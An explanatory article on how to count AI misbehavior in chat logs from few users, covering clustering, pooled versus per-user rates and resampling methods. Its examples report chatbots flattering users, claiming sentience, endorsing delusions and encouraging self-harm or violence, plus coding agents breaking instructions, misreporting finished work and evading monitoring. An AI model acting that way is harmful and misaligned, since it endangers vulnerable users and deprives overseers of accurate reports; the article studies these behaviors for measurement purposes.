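# Estimating how common and how general AI misbehavior is from the chat logs of a few users

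## What are these transcript sets, and why is counting messages not enough?

A chat log, or transcript, is a record of what a person typed to an AI system and the system's replies. Researchers collect these logs to learn how large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, behave in everyday use. They often want to know how common a harmful behavior is, such as flattery, claims to be conscious or dangerous medical advice. The companies that run the chatbots hold the logs of many millions of people but publish mostly summary figures, so outside researchers often rely on individuals who share their own chat histories. One heavy user can supply tens of thousands of messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 users, an average of more than 20,000 per person.

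A percentage taken over that many messages is accurate to a fraction of a point for some purposes, but usually not as an estimate for chatbot users in general. Messages from one person's logs tend to resemble each other, and a few people can differ a great deal from everyone else.

### Messages, conversations, users and model versions

In transcript data, messages are grouped into conversations, and conversations are grouped by user. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) defines a conversation as one ChatGPT session containing a sequence of messages, each with a sender (the user, the chatbot or a software tool), text and metadata. A user is one person who supplied logs, together with all of that person's conversations.

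Other researchers divide chat logs into different units. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts turns, each made up of one user query and its reply, so a log of 1,000 messages becomes about 500 turns. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform, groups messages into rounds, each made up of one user message and everything the chatbot sends before the user's next message. Logs from coding agents, which write and edit software on a user's instructions, also record tool calls, such as file edits or commands that the agent runs. The collection in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) has about 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or roughly nine calls per prompt. A failure rate per tool call is therefore very different from a failure rate per prompt, even when both come from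 the same logs.

The model version does not fit neatly into this stack, because many users talk to the same version and one user may pass through several. The logs that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, for example, run from December 2022 to February 2026 and from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 family. An apparent difference between two users may therefore be a difference between two models. ChatGPT's export files normally record which model wrote a reply, but researchers do not always receive that information. Moore and colleagues could not determine the model for nine of their 19 users.

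Some transcript sets don't reliably identify users. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used two large public collections of chatbot conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifier, and WildChat has only a scrambled form of the internet address, which identifies people roughly because a household can share an address and one person can use several.

### How the logs reach researchers

Many sets consist of donated chat exports. ChatGPT lets users download their complete history, and researchers ask people to upload the file. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through a crowdsourcing platform and paid them for 202,590 conversations. A script on each participant's own computer removed names and email addresses before the upload. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes 300 users who requested the same kind of file under the right of access in the GDPR,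 the European data protection law, and passed it on. Dash and colleagues analyzed 80 people from that collection, which excluded occasional users by requiring at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The 19-user study combined uploads through an online survey with logs from a support group for people harmed by chatbots.

In opt-in logging, by contrast, recording starts before anyone knows what the sessions will contain. For *SWE-chat*, developers installed an open-source tool from Entire.io that saves each coding-agent session next to the code in a public repository, the shared folder of a software project. By September 2026 this had produced almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier release of *SWE-chat* with session histories that developers exported with another tool, for a total of 20,574 sessions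 from 1,639 repositories. These repository counts don't give the number of developers, because several developers may work in one repository and one developer may own several. The sessions are also unevenly spread, with about 16% of those in *SWE-chat* coming from Entire.io's own repository. Baumann and colleagues note that the log may never reach the collection if a user gives up on a session and keeps none of the agent's work.

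Organizations can also study their own staff's logs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), using 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical employees produced in one month with the coding agent Claude Code, or about 760 per person. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has analyzed its employees' use of it in a similar way. Staff logs are convenient and fairly complete, but they come from a handful of colleagues with similar jobs. People who run several agents at once also generate overlapping transcripts, and METR advises against treating one person's transcripts as independent observations.

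### Estimates, standard errors and confidence intervals

To count a behavior, researchers must decide whether each message shows it. Few teams can read several hundred thousand messages by hand, so they often use an LLM annotator, a language model that labels each message as showing the behavior or not. The annotator makes mistakes, which add another source of error to the results.

Suppose the labels are correct. A researcher picks 1,000 chatbot users at random, takes one reply from each, and finds that 450 of the replies flatter the user. The share of 45% is an estimate: a value computed from a sample to approximate an unknown value in a larger group, here the rate among all users. Another 1,000 users would have given a slightly different share, perhaps 44% or 47%. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from one such sample to the next. For a share p among n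 observations the usual formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for tests that a model can only pass or fail, is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With p = 0.45 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0157, or about 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 41.9% to 48.1%. The margin of error is the distance to either side, 3.1 points.

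The "95%" means that over very many studies, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. The guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that this holds only if all the assumptions behind the computation are correct. The "95%" does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 41.9% and 48.1%.

One of those assumptions is that the replies are independent, and the formula's derivation relies on it when adding variances. Each reply scores 1 if it flatters and 0 if it does not. The variance of one score, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, is p(1 − p). Variances of independent quantities add, so the total over n replies has variance np(1 − p). The share is the total divided by n, so its variance is np(1 − p)/n² = p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root of that. If the scores are not independent,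 the variance of the total also includes a term for every pair of replies, and that term is positive whenever the two replies tend to agree.

Two observations are independent, roughly, if knowing one tells you nothing about the other once you know the overall rate. Replies to 1,000 randomly chosen users are close to independent, but replies to a single user are not. An LLM produces each reply from the whole conversation so far, and the user then responds to that reply, so earlier messages affect later ones, as Schessl (2026) argues in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*. The rate of a behavior also varies between conversations, with some showing it throughout and others not at all.

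A user's separate conversations are still related, because the same person returns with the same interests and habits, and ChatGPT's memory feature can bring details from earlier conversations into later ones. In the largest group of conversations that Kireyev examined, 92.9% came from an internet address that appeared more than once, often with nearly identical requests.

*Data analysis in medical education research* describes a small-scale version of the same mistake. Six residents each interpreted eight electrocardiograms, and the analysts treated the result as a sample of 48. A resident who reads one electrocardiogram badly will probably read the next one badly too, so the effective sample size is somewhere between six and 48. Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect.

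### Two users and 20,000 replies

In an invented example, users A and B each write 10,000 messages, and the chatbot answers every one. It flatters user A in 80% of its replies and user B in 10%. That makes 9,000 flattering replies out of 20,000, for a pooled rate (positive messages divided by all messages) of 45%. The formula gives a standard error of 0.35 points and a margin of about 0.7 points. A researcher who relied on it would report 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from 44.3% to 45.7%.

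Neither user's rate was anywhere near 45%. The interval also doesn't help predict the rate for a third user, C, which could be 5% or 95% without contradicting the data. If C also contributes 10,000 replies, the pooled rate drops to 30% if none of them flatters and rises to 63% if all of them do. In either case, adding one user moves the pooled rate by more than twenty times the stated margin.

Collecting more messages from A and B would make the interval more misleading, because it would narrow while the data still came from only two people. With a million messages from each, the margin would shrink to 0.07 points.

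We can calculate how badly the interval fails if we also invent the population. Suppose half of all users have a rate of 80% and the other half 10%, so the average across users is 45%. A researcher who draws two users at random gets one of each kind half the time, and the interval then contains 45%. The rest of the time both users are of the same kind, and the researcher reports a figure close to 80% or 10%, again with a margin below one point. The 95% interval therefore contains the true average in about half of such studies. If users' rates were instead spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would contain the true average in only about 3 studies out of 100.

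### Three different questions

Whether 45% is a good answer depends on the question, and readers of such studies can easily confuse three of them.

The simplest question is whether the behavior happened at all. One authentic, correctly labeled reply is enough to show that it did, regardless of the number of users or the standard error. For grave behaviors, such as encouraging someone to commit suicide, a single case may be reason enough to act. But a behavior that never appears in the logs of A and B may still be common in other people's logs.

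A reader may also want to know how often the behavior happened among these users during the period the logs cover. If the logs are complete, a plain count gives the answer, which is 45% of all replies, with 80% for A and 10% for B. There is no sampling error, so the margin of 0.7 points doesn't apply. The average of the two users' rates is also 45%, but only because both users have the same number of replies. The formula is useful when researchers label only some of the replies. If they pick 2,000 of the 20,000 at random, it gives a margin of about two points for the pooled rate of A and B. That margin is sound because the random draw makes the selected replies practically independent as a sample of those 20,000.

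How often the behavior happens among users in general is harder to estimate, and it is usually what a headline percentage seems to describe. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction for AI tests, between a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a test and its accuracy on all similar questions. The intervals for all similar questions are wider because they allow for which questions happened to enter the test. In transcript research, users take the place of questions. An interval for users in general has to allow for which people happened to enter the data, and it can do so reliably only if they entered by something like chance, which paid volunteers and members of a support group did not. Even if A and B had been chosen at random, a researcher estimating the average rate across all users would have only two observations,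 80% and 10%.

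## What have studies of logs from few users reported, and how did they count?

During 2025, news reports and lawsuits described people who had developed delusions while talking to a chatbot. Researchers had little evidence to check these accounts against. One published case study covered one patient, and a review of psychiatrists' notes found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but neither used the chat logs. Moore and colleagues obtained the logs of 19 such people and had a language model label every message.

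### How the 19 users entered the study

The team ran an online survey from September 2025 to January 2026 that let volunteers upload their chat history. The call for volunteers gave the topic as how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. The team advertised the survey on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. More logs came from the support group, a nonprofit called the Human Line Project. Journalists also referred a few of the users who had already told their stories to the press.

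The researchers then dropped logs in languages other than English, files that were hard to parse (such as images) and logs that did not appear to show delusions. All 19 users showed delusional thinking because the last exclusion required it, so this is not a finding.

Nine of the logs contain pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of faster-than-light travel, and nine contain discussions of whether the AI is sentient. Six users developed rituals with the chatbot and four believed they had supernatural powers. One user, who thought that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

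### How the messages are spread across users

The 391,562 messages belong to 4,761 conversations. The table lists the users by the number of messages they supplied, with the chatbot's replies included.

| User | Messages | Conversations | Share of all messages | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121,415 | 984 | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| 2 | 67,759 | 323 | 17.3% | 48.3% |
| 3 | 32,353 | 83 | 8.3% | 56.6% |
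| 4 | 28,622 | 551 | 7.3% | 63.9% |
| 5 | 25,657 | 527 | 6.6% | 70.4% |
| 6 | 25,197 | 351 | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| 7 | 17,952 | 624 | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| 8 | 17,371 | 154 | 4.4% | 85.9% |
| 9 | 14,908 | 455 | 3.8% | 89.7% |
| 10 | 12,062 | 356 | 3.1% | 92.8% |
| 11 | 8,927 | 119 | 2.3% | 95.1% |
| 12 | 5,677 | 120 | 1.4% | 96.5% |
| 13 | 5,311 | 50 | 1.4% | 97.9% |
| 14 | 4,945 | 59 | 1.3% | 99.1% |
| 15 | 1,302 | 1 | 0.3% | 99.5% |
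| 16 | 797 | 1 | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| 17 | 749 | 1 | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| 18 | 433 | 1 | 0.1% | 100.0% |
| 19 | 125 | 1 | 0.03% | 100.0% |

The largest contributor supplied 31% of the messages, the top two supplied 48% and the top five supplied 70%. The five smallest contributors supplied one conversation each, which together made up 0.9% of the messages. Few of the 19 users were therefore close to the average of about 20,600 messages. The median was 12,062.

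Conversation lengths are just as uneven. Half of the conversations have 14 messages or fewer, while the longest, from user 2, has 5,067. Readers can easily confuse users, conversations and messages. *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, an article from Stanford's own AI institute, HAI, describes the material as "19 real conversations".

The concentration also limits comparisons between models. About 81% of the messages with a known model came from chats with GPT-4o and 12% from chats with GPT-5. Only user 6 talked mostly to GPT-5 and accounts for roughly 40% of the GPT-5 messages. Moore and colleagues found flattery and delusions in the GPT-5 chats too, but say they have too little data to compare the two models.

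Even the number of messages depends on how the researchers handled edited messages and regenerated replies. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, which branches each time a user edits an earlier message or asks for a new version of a reply. The researchers kept one branch per conversation, normally the one the user had last been on, so the count leaves out most replies that users rejected and regenerated.

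### Twenty-eight codes and an LLM annotator

In this kind of research, a code is a defined behavior that a message either shows or does not show. Team members read samples of all the logs, and three logs in full, and drew up 53 candidate codes, which they later reduced to 28. Some codes describe the chatbot's behavior, such as claiming to be sentient or dismissing counterevidence, and others describe the user's, such as expressing suicidal thoughts. The team chose codes partly for their potential for harm and partly for how common the behaviors were in these logs, so high rates for some codes are unsurprising. Other people's logs might have led to a different list.

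The LLM annotator was Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It read each message with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well the message matched a code. For most codes, a score of at least 7 counted as a match, but the codes for self-harm, violence and a few others required at least 9. In a check on 560 labels, the annotator agreed with the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time. Two researchers also read every message it flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent, and used only the confirmed messages in their analyses.

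### What the study found, and the unit behind each figure

The best-known figures are the shares of messages that showed each behavior. Chatbots showed sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, in more than 70% of their messages. They gave praise or encouragement in 65%, ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.5% of their own messages. More than 45% of all messages, from users and chatbots together, showed signs of delusion.

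All of these are user-average rates. The team computed a percentage for each user and then took the mean of the 19 percentages, so user 19, with 125 messages, counts as much as user 1, with 121,415. The confidence intervals for the broad categories also reflect uncertainty in a mean across 19 users. This is not clear from the abstract, where a phrase such as "15.5% of user messages" reads like a share of all messages. The user average and the share of all messages are close for some codes but far apart for others.

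The paper also reports user prevalence, the share of users in whose logs a behavior occurs, but it uses more than one threshold. In one passage, all 19 users express romantic interest in the chatbot, and in another, 15 do. The lower figure matches a table that counts only users with at least five such messages, and the higher one probably requires just one. One message is a weak criterion in logs of this size, because an annotator that wrongly flags one message in a thousand would be expected to produce dozens of false matches in the log of user 1.

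Moore and colleagues used a regression, with each message as a data point, to estimate how each code related to conversation length. They compared the number of messages remaining in the conversation after messages with and without the code at the same relative position. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. They treat this as a correlation, since such messages could prolong a conversation or could be more likely in conversations that are long for other reasons.

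The intervals for these results use standard errors clustered by user. Clustering allows for any correlation among one user's messages and assumes only that different users are independent, which usually makes the interval wider. It doesn't change the estimate, in which every message still has equal weight. Users 1 and 2 therefore supply almost half of the data behind the estimate, and the conversation with 5,067 messages counts as about 2,500 data points in the regression for any one code.

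The study measured how the chatbot responded after a user disclosed suicidal or violent thoughts. The team treated each disclosure as a separate trial and counted a behavior as present if it appeared at least once in the next three messages. After suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%.

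The intervals around these percentages depend only on the number of disclosures, so forty violent messages from one person would count as forty independent trials, as if forty people had each written one. The paper's unit is therefore the user when it reports how common sycophancy is, but the single message when it reports how chatbots respond to people in crisis.

The same method produced the statement that a chatbot is 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest after the user has done so. According to the figure's caption, that number is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The chatbot expressed romantic interest in 45,086 messages, or about 12% of all messages in the logs. By the study's own formula, this gives a baseline chance of roughly 31% for any stretch of three messages. The probability can't be 7.4 times as high,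 because that would be far above 100%. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises the probability from 31% to about 77%, which is about two and a half times as high.

### Figures that disagree

The paper gives inconsistent values for two results. Sycophancy appears in more than 80% of chatbot messages according to the introduction, but in more than 70% according to the figure it refers to. The rate of encouraging violence is a third of cases in the introduction and the figure, but 17% in the results text. The 17% may mistakenly be the rate for *discouraging* violence, which is 16.7% in the figure.

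The paper appeared in the proceedings of FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Moore and colleagues give more than 70% for sycophancy, 33.3% for encouragement of violence and 15 of 19 for romantic interest on the project page that carries the conference citation. These are the values to quote, although the 33.3% is still a share of messages and does not measure the share of users.

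### Who influences whom

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, uses the same logs to study whether chatbots contribute to delusions or merely reflect them. There might be a feedback loop in which the user voices a false belief, the chatbot affirms it, and the user becomes more convinced. Or the delusion might have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot said. The paper covers 390,447 messages from the 19 users, about 1,100 fewer than the first paper. Both papers report the same numbers of messages labeled as delusional, 27,677 from users and 59,822 from chatbots.

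Their model predicts whether a message will endorse a delusion from the delusional messages that came before it. A version in which the user and chatbot could each influence the other's later messages fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot could not influence the user. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and it was the larger of the two after about two turns. The largest effect over time was the chatbot's effect on itself, as it tended to keep endorsing a delusion once it had started.

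In this analysis, "effect" means only that one side's earlier messages help predict the other side's later ones. A worsening mental state or a change of topic could make delusional messages more likely on both sides without either side persuading the other. The authors acknowledge this kind of problem and argue that an experiment to settle the question would be unethical.

Mehta and colleagues' model gives each user a separate baseline and separate strengths of influence. The resulting 95% interval for the chatbot's average influence on users extends about 30% to either side of the estimate, even with 390,447 messages. The intervals for how quickly influence fades are much narrower, at roughly 5% to 12% to either side, partly because the researchers assumed the same rates of fading for all 19 users. They also warn that 19 users are too few to estimate reliably how much people differ.

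The two papers describe the same people, so they do not independently confirm each other. For a related study, *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine users. Moore and colleagues report that many of the users they studied took part in those interviews. The interviews can corroborate what happened to these individuals, but they add few or no new people.

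Researchers can do without volunteers by writing the user's messages themselves. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports an audit of 56 such conversations, each 20 turns long. The audit measured how far different models encourage or resist delusional and conspiratorial thinking, and whether a model behaves differently in a chat app than through the programming interface that most tests use. It produced about 1,100 turns but at most 56 independent observations, and fewer if several conversations share a script or an account. Such a test gives every model comparable input, which donated logs cannot do, but it doesn't measure how often real users write messages like these.

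### Seven employees and their coding agents

Studies of coding-agent logs face the same counting problems, even when they don't measure misbehavior. METR used its 5,305 staff transcripts to estimate how much time Claude Code saved seven employees in January 2026. For each person and day, an LLM estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same output without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the employee spent, which it measured by counting ten-minute windows with at least one typed message.

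The seven employees' time-savings factors ranged from 2.1 to 11.6. METR then resampled each person's days to allow for day-to-day variation, and reported a range of about 1.5 to 13. This range describes the spread across those seven people and is not a confidence interval for the average employee or for programmers in general. METR regards the factors as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity, partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

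The employee with the highest factor was also by far the heaviest user, with 26 active days of more than 11 hours each, or about 49% of all the hours in METR's figures. The unweighted average of the seven factors is 5.1, and the average weighted by hours is about 8.

The same employee also affects METR's finding that people saved more time on days when they ran more agents at once. This person ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Some of the pattern may therefore reflect one person's skills and projects, and METR does not claim that running more agents caused the savings. Its advice against treating one person's transcripts as independent comes from this part of the work.

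### Large sets of coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* studies misbehavior in a broad sense, defining misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible through the developer's corrections or objections. An LLM found 16,118 such episodes in 20,574 sessions. The agent violated an explicit instruction or limit in 38% of the episodes and misreported its own work in 23%, for example by saying a feature was finished when it did not run. These percentages are shares of episodes, not sessions. About 90% of the episodes took up the developer's effort and reduced their trust but did not damage the software.

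Misalignment also tended to persist. A session contained a misaligned episode 51.9% of the time when the previous session in the same repository had one, and 33.6% of the time when it did not. The researchers' interpretation is that certain faults recur because an agent may repeat an error until someone fixes its source.

But the same numbers can arise when no session affects the next. Suppose half of all sessions come from repositories where 62% of sessions are misaligned, and half from repositories where 20% are. A misaligned session then probably comes from the first group, so the next session in that repository is also more likely to be misaligned. The misalignment rate would be 52% after a misaligned session and 34% after a clean one, almost exactly the rates observed. Under either explanation, sessions from the same repository resemble each other.

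The researchers nevertheless compared types of coding tool using chi-square and Mann–Whitney tests, which assume independent observations. They repeated the comparisons within one of their two data sources and found differences in the same directions. This guards against differences between the sources, but a few very active repositories could still drive the results. The paper also doesn't report the number of developers.

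Baumann and colleagues report that *SWE-chat* contains almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, or about 30 per user, and that 78% of the users contributed more than one session. That is far more people than 19 chatbot users or seven employees. But 16% of the sessions came from Entire.io's own repository. That is more than 2,800 sessions, roughly as many as 90 average users would contribute.

Users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts overall, but when the researchers grouped prompts by topic, the rate reached 74% for work on version-control metadata, the records of how code has changed. Of the prompts in that group, 61% came from Entire.io's repository, where developers build a tool for this kind of work, so the high rate may reflect that team and its project more than the task. The researchers caution that single repositories dominate two other topic groups.

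The overall figures also changed as new contributors joined. Between the April and September 2026 releases, the number of repositories rose from 205 to 707, and the share of agent-written code that survived into the final version rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Agents may have improved in those months, but the contributors also changed, and Claude Code fell from 85% to 69% of sessions. It isn't possible to tell from the two survival rates alone how much of the rise came from each of these causes.

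Most of the paper's results are shares of sessions, prompts or lines of code, not adjusted for users who appear more than once. An exception is the growing share of sessions in which the agent writes nearly all the code. Baumann and colleagues tested this trend with a mixed-effects regression, which lets groups of observations have different baselines, but they do not state whether the groups are users or repositories.

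They also cite an analysis of *SWE-chat* by the research group Transluce, which found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of sessions and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8%. A rate of 1.9% of sessions could mean that the behavior occurs occasionally for many developers or frequently in a few projects.

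## Is the rate per message or per user?

In the earlier example, the chatbot flattered user A in 80% of its replies and user B in 10%, and each user received 10,000 replies, so the pooled rate was 45%. If A had received 90,000 replies, the chatbot would have flattered A 72,000 times and B 1,000 times, and the pooled rate would have been 73%. If B had received 90,000 replies and A 10,000, it would have been 17%. The average of the two users' own rates is 45% in every case.

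### Three rates and their uses

Suppose a study has k users. User i has nᵢ messages that could show the behavior, and yᵢ of them do, so this user's own rate is pᵢ = yᵢ / nᵢ. For a chatbot behavior, nᵢ counts only the chatbot's messages. Then

pooled rate = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

user-average rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

user prevalence = (number of users with yᵢ ≥ t) / k

The threshold t is the smallest number of positive messages for which a user counts as affected.

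A company that scans every message and sends the suspicious ones to human reviewers needs the pooled rate, because the reviewers' workload depends on the number of flagged messages. The user-average rate is the chance of finding the behavior if you pick a user at random and then pick one of that user's messages at random. It is closer to a typical user's experience, but it can still be far from every individual's rate, as with A and B. User prevalence measures how many people encountered the behavior at all.

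For severe behaviors, prevalence is often the most useful of these, because harmless messages lower the other two. A user who receives instructions for self-harm once in 100 replies has a rate of 1%. If that happens once in 10,000 replies, the rate is 0.01%, but the instructions are just as dangerous.

Medical statisticians face the same choice in cluster-randomized trials, which assign whole clusters of people, such as hospitals or schools, to a treatment. Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026), in *CRT-Estimands Framework*, ask researchers to define exactly what they are estimating (the estimand), including whether the average gives equal weight to each person or to each cluster. In their invented example, a treatment has an effect of 5 in two clusters of 10 people each and an effect of 1 in two clusters of 100 people each. The average effect is 1.4 if every person counts equally and 3 if every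 cluster does. In chat logs, messages correspond to people and users to clusters.

Researchers often don't say which average they are estimating. The review *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials* found 11 trials whose methods can target either average, and none of them clearly stated which one was intended. Only three trials in the whole review reported the size of each cluster. Moore and colleagues did publish the size of each of their 19 logs.

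### The three rates in the 19-user study

For each code, the table by Moore and colleagues lists the number of positive messages, the user-average rate and the share of users with at least five positive messages. Its caption also describes a pooled rate, but the table has no such column. The denominators needed to calculate that rate are in the companion paper by Mehta and colleagues, which reports 209,526 chatbot messages and 180,921 user messages. The two papers' totals differ slightly, which could change the pooled rates below by about a third of a percentage point at most.

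| Behavior | Positive messages | Pooled rate | User-average rate | Users with at least five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 45,086 | 21.5% | 9.1% | 14 of 19 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 24,678 | 13.6% | 5.8% | 15 of 19 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 50,613 | 24.2% | 21.2% | 18 of 19 |
| Chatbot praises or encourages | 134,628 | 64.3% | 65.0% | 19 of 19 |
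| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 59,822 | 28.6% | 29.4% | 19 of 19 |
| User endorses a delusion | 27,677 | 15.3% | 15.5% | 18 of 19 |

Chatbots expressed romantic interest in more than one in five of their messages overall, but the rate for the average user was about one in eleven. For praise and delusions, the per-message and per-user rates differ by less than a percentage point.

The abstract's 21.2% for claims of sentience is one of the figures that read like shares of all messages but are averages of each user's rate. The rate across all messages pooled together is 24.2%. For delusional user messages, Moore and colleagues give 15.5% and Mehta and colleagues give 15.3%. Both papers use the same labels, but the figures differ because Moore and colleagues averaged over users, while Mehta and colleagues pooled the messages.

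Moore and colleagues don't publish each user's rate, but their totals show that at least one of the two heaviest users, users 1 and 2, must have received many of the romantic messages. The average rate across the 19 users is 9.1%, so their individual rates add up to about 173%. If users 1 and 2 had received no romantic messages, the total would be highest with user 3 at 100% and user 4 at 73%. That would make about 28,600 messages if the chatbot wrote a little over half of each log, as it did overall, but the actual total is 45,086.

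### Informative cluster size

The pooled rate and the user average differ when how much people write is related to how often the behavior occurs. Statisticians call this informative cluster size. The gap has a simple formula:

pooled rate − user-average rate = Cov(n, p) / n̄

Here n̄ is the mean number of messages per user. The covariance, Cov(n, p), measures whether users with more messages tend to have higher rates. It is the average over all users of each user's distance from the mean number of messages multiplied by their distance from the mean rate. If A has 90,000 replies and B has 10,000, the mean number of replies is 50,000. A is 40,000 replies above that mean and 35 percentage points above the mean rate, and B is equally far below both. Each product is 40,000 × 0.35 = 14,000, so the covariance is 14,000 and the gap is 14,000 / 50,000 = 0.28, which is the difference between 73% and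 45%.

The standard examples come from biology and medicine. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) describes pregnant animals exposed to a toxic substance. The most susceptible mothers lose more fetuses, so they have smaller litters, and more of their surviving pups have birth defects. A birth defect rate pooled across all pups would therefore give these mothers too little weight if the question is about mothers. Similarly, dental patients with few remaining teeth tend to have the least healthy teeth.

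Cluster size is uninformative if a message picked at random from a user's log has the same expected chance of being positive whatever the length of the log. The pooled and user-average rates can be equal even when this condition fails. For example, if very light and very heavy users both had high rates and everyone else had low ones, the covariance between log length and rate could still be zero, which would make the pooled and user-average rates equal.

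The link in chat logs has several plausible explanations. Romantic talk may keep people chatting, or lonely people may both write more and seek romance. The link can also be negative, for example if users irritated by flattery soon give up on a chatbot that flatters them. The gap between the two rates is the same whatever the cause, so researchers can't use it to work out which explanation is right.

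### Giving every user equal weight

For a simple rate, researchers can compute the user average directly. It is less obvious how to give users equal weight in a regression, for instance one that relates a behavior to the length of the conversation. In 2001 the statisticians Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg introduced within-cluster resampling for such cases. It works as follows:

1. Pick one message at random from each user. In the 19-user study, this gives 19 messages from 19 different people.
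2. Run the analysis on these messages alone. For a rate, this means computing the share that show the behavior.
3. Repeat both steps many times, with new random picks.
4. Average the results.

With users A and B, each round has two replies. Both are flattering with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and exactly one is with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The average share of flattering replies over many rounds is therefore 0.08 × 1 + 0.74 × ½ = 0.45. The number of replies in each log doesn't appear in the calculation, so A's 90,000 replies have no more influence than B's 10,000.

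Each round also produces an estimate of its own variance, which is large because the round uses so few messages. *Multiple outputation*, which extends the method to many other kinds of analysis, estimates the variance of the final result as the average of the rounds' variance estimates minus the variance of the results across rounds. The subtraction removes the randomness that comes from using only one message per user. With a limited number of rounds, the answer can be negative, which is impossible for a real variance. *Novel Non-Negative Variance Estimator for (Modified) Within-Cluster Resampling* (2019) proposes an alternative that avoids this. A later variant, *Within-cluster resampling for multilevel models under informative cluster size* (Lee, Kim and Skinner, 2019), draws a fixed number of observations from each cluster.

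Inverse-size weighting achieves much the same without random draws. Every message stays in the analysis, but each of user i's messages gets a weight of 1/nᵢ. A user with 100 messages then has 100 weights of 0.01, and a user with 10,000 has 10,000 weights of 0.0001. In both cases they add up to 1, which is the purpose of the weights, as *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* explains. For a rate, the weighted mean is

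(y₁/n₁ + y₂/n₂ + … + yₖ/nₖ) / k,

which is exactly the user average. In a regression, the results of weighting and resampling converge as the number of users grows, according to Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*. With only 19 users, they could still differ somewhat.

Moore and colleagues gave every message equal weight in the regression that related each code to conversation length. Inverse-size weights would change that regression considerably. One message from user 19 would count as much as 971 from user 1, and the five users who supplied a single conversation each would have 26% of the total weight instead of 0.9%. The result would describe users better but depend heavily on a few short logs.

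Mixed-effects models, another common tool for grouped data, don't remove the need to choose between the per-message and per-user rates. The case study *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* points out that the standard versions can be biased for both averages when cluster size is informative.

### Thresholds and exposure

User prevalence gives each person equal weight, but it depends on the threshold and on how much of each person's chat history the researchers have. The two counts of users who expressed romantic interest, 19 and 15, probably reflect thresholds of one and five messages. If so, four users wrote between one and four such messages each, and excluding them lowers prevalence from 100% to 79%.

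The same threshold is also much stricter for some users than for others. User 19's log has 125 messages, perhaps 67 of them from the chatbot, so five positive replies would be about 7% of the chatbot's messages. User 1's log has around 65,000 chatbot messages, so five would be less than 0.01%.

Even with a threshold of one, a longer log gives a behavior more chances to appear. If each reply shows it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one case in n replies is

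1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a behavior that occurs in one reply per thousand, the formula gives a 6.5% chance of seeing at least one case in 67 replies, 63% in 1,000 and practically 100% in 65,000. Users 1 and 19 could therefore face the same risk per reply, yet a study would almost certainly count user 1 as affected and probably count user 19 as unaffected. Real cases tend to come in bunches, so the chance of seeing at least one rises more slowly with the number of replies than the formula suggests.

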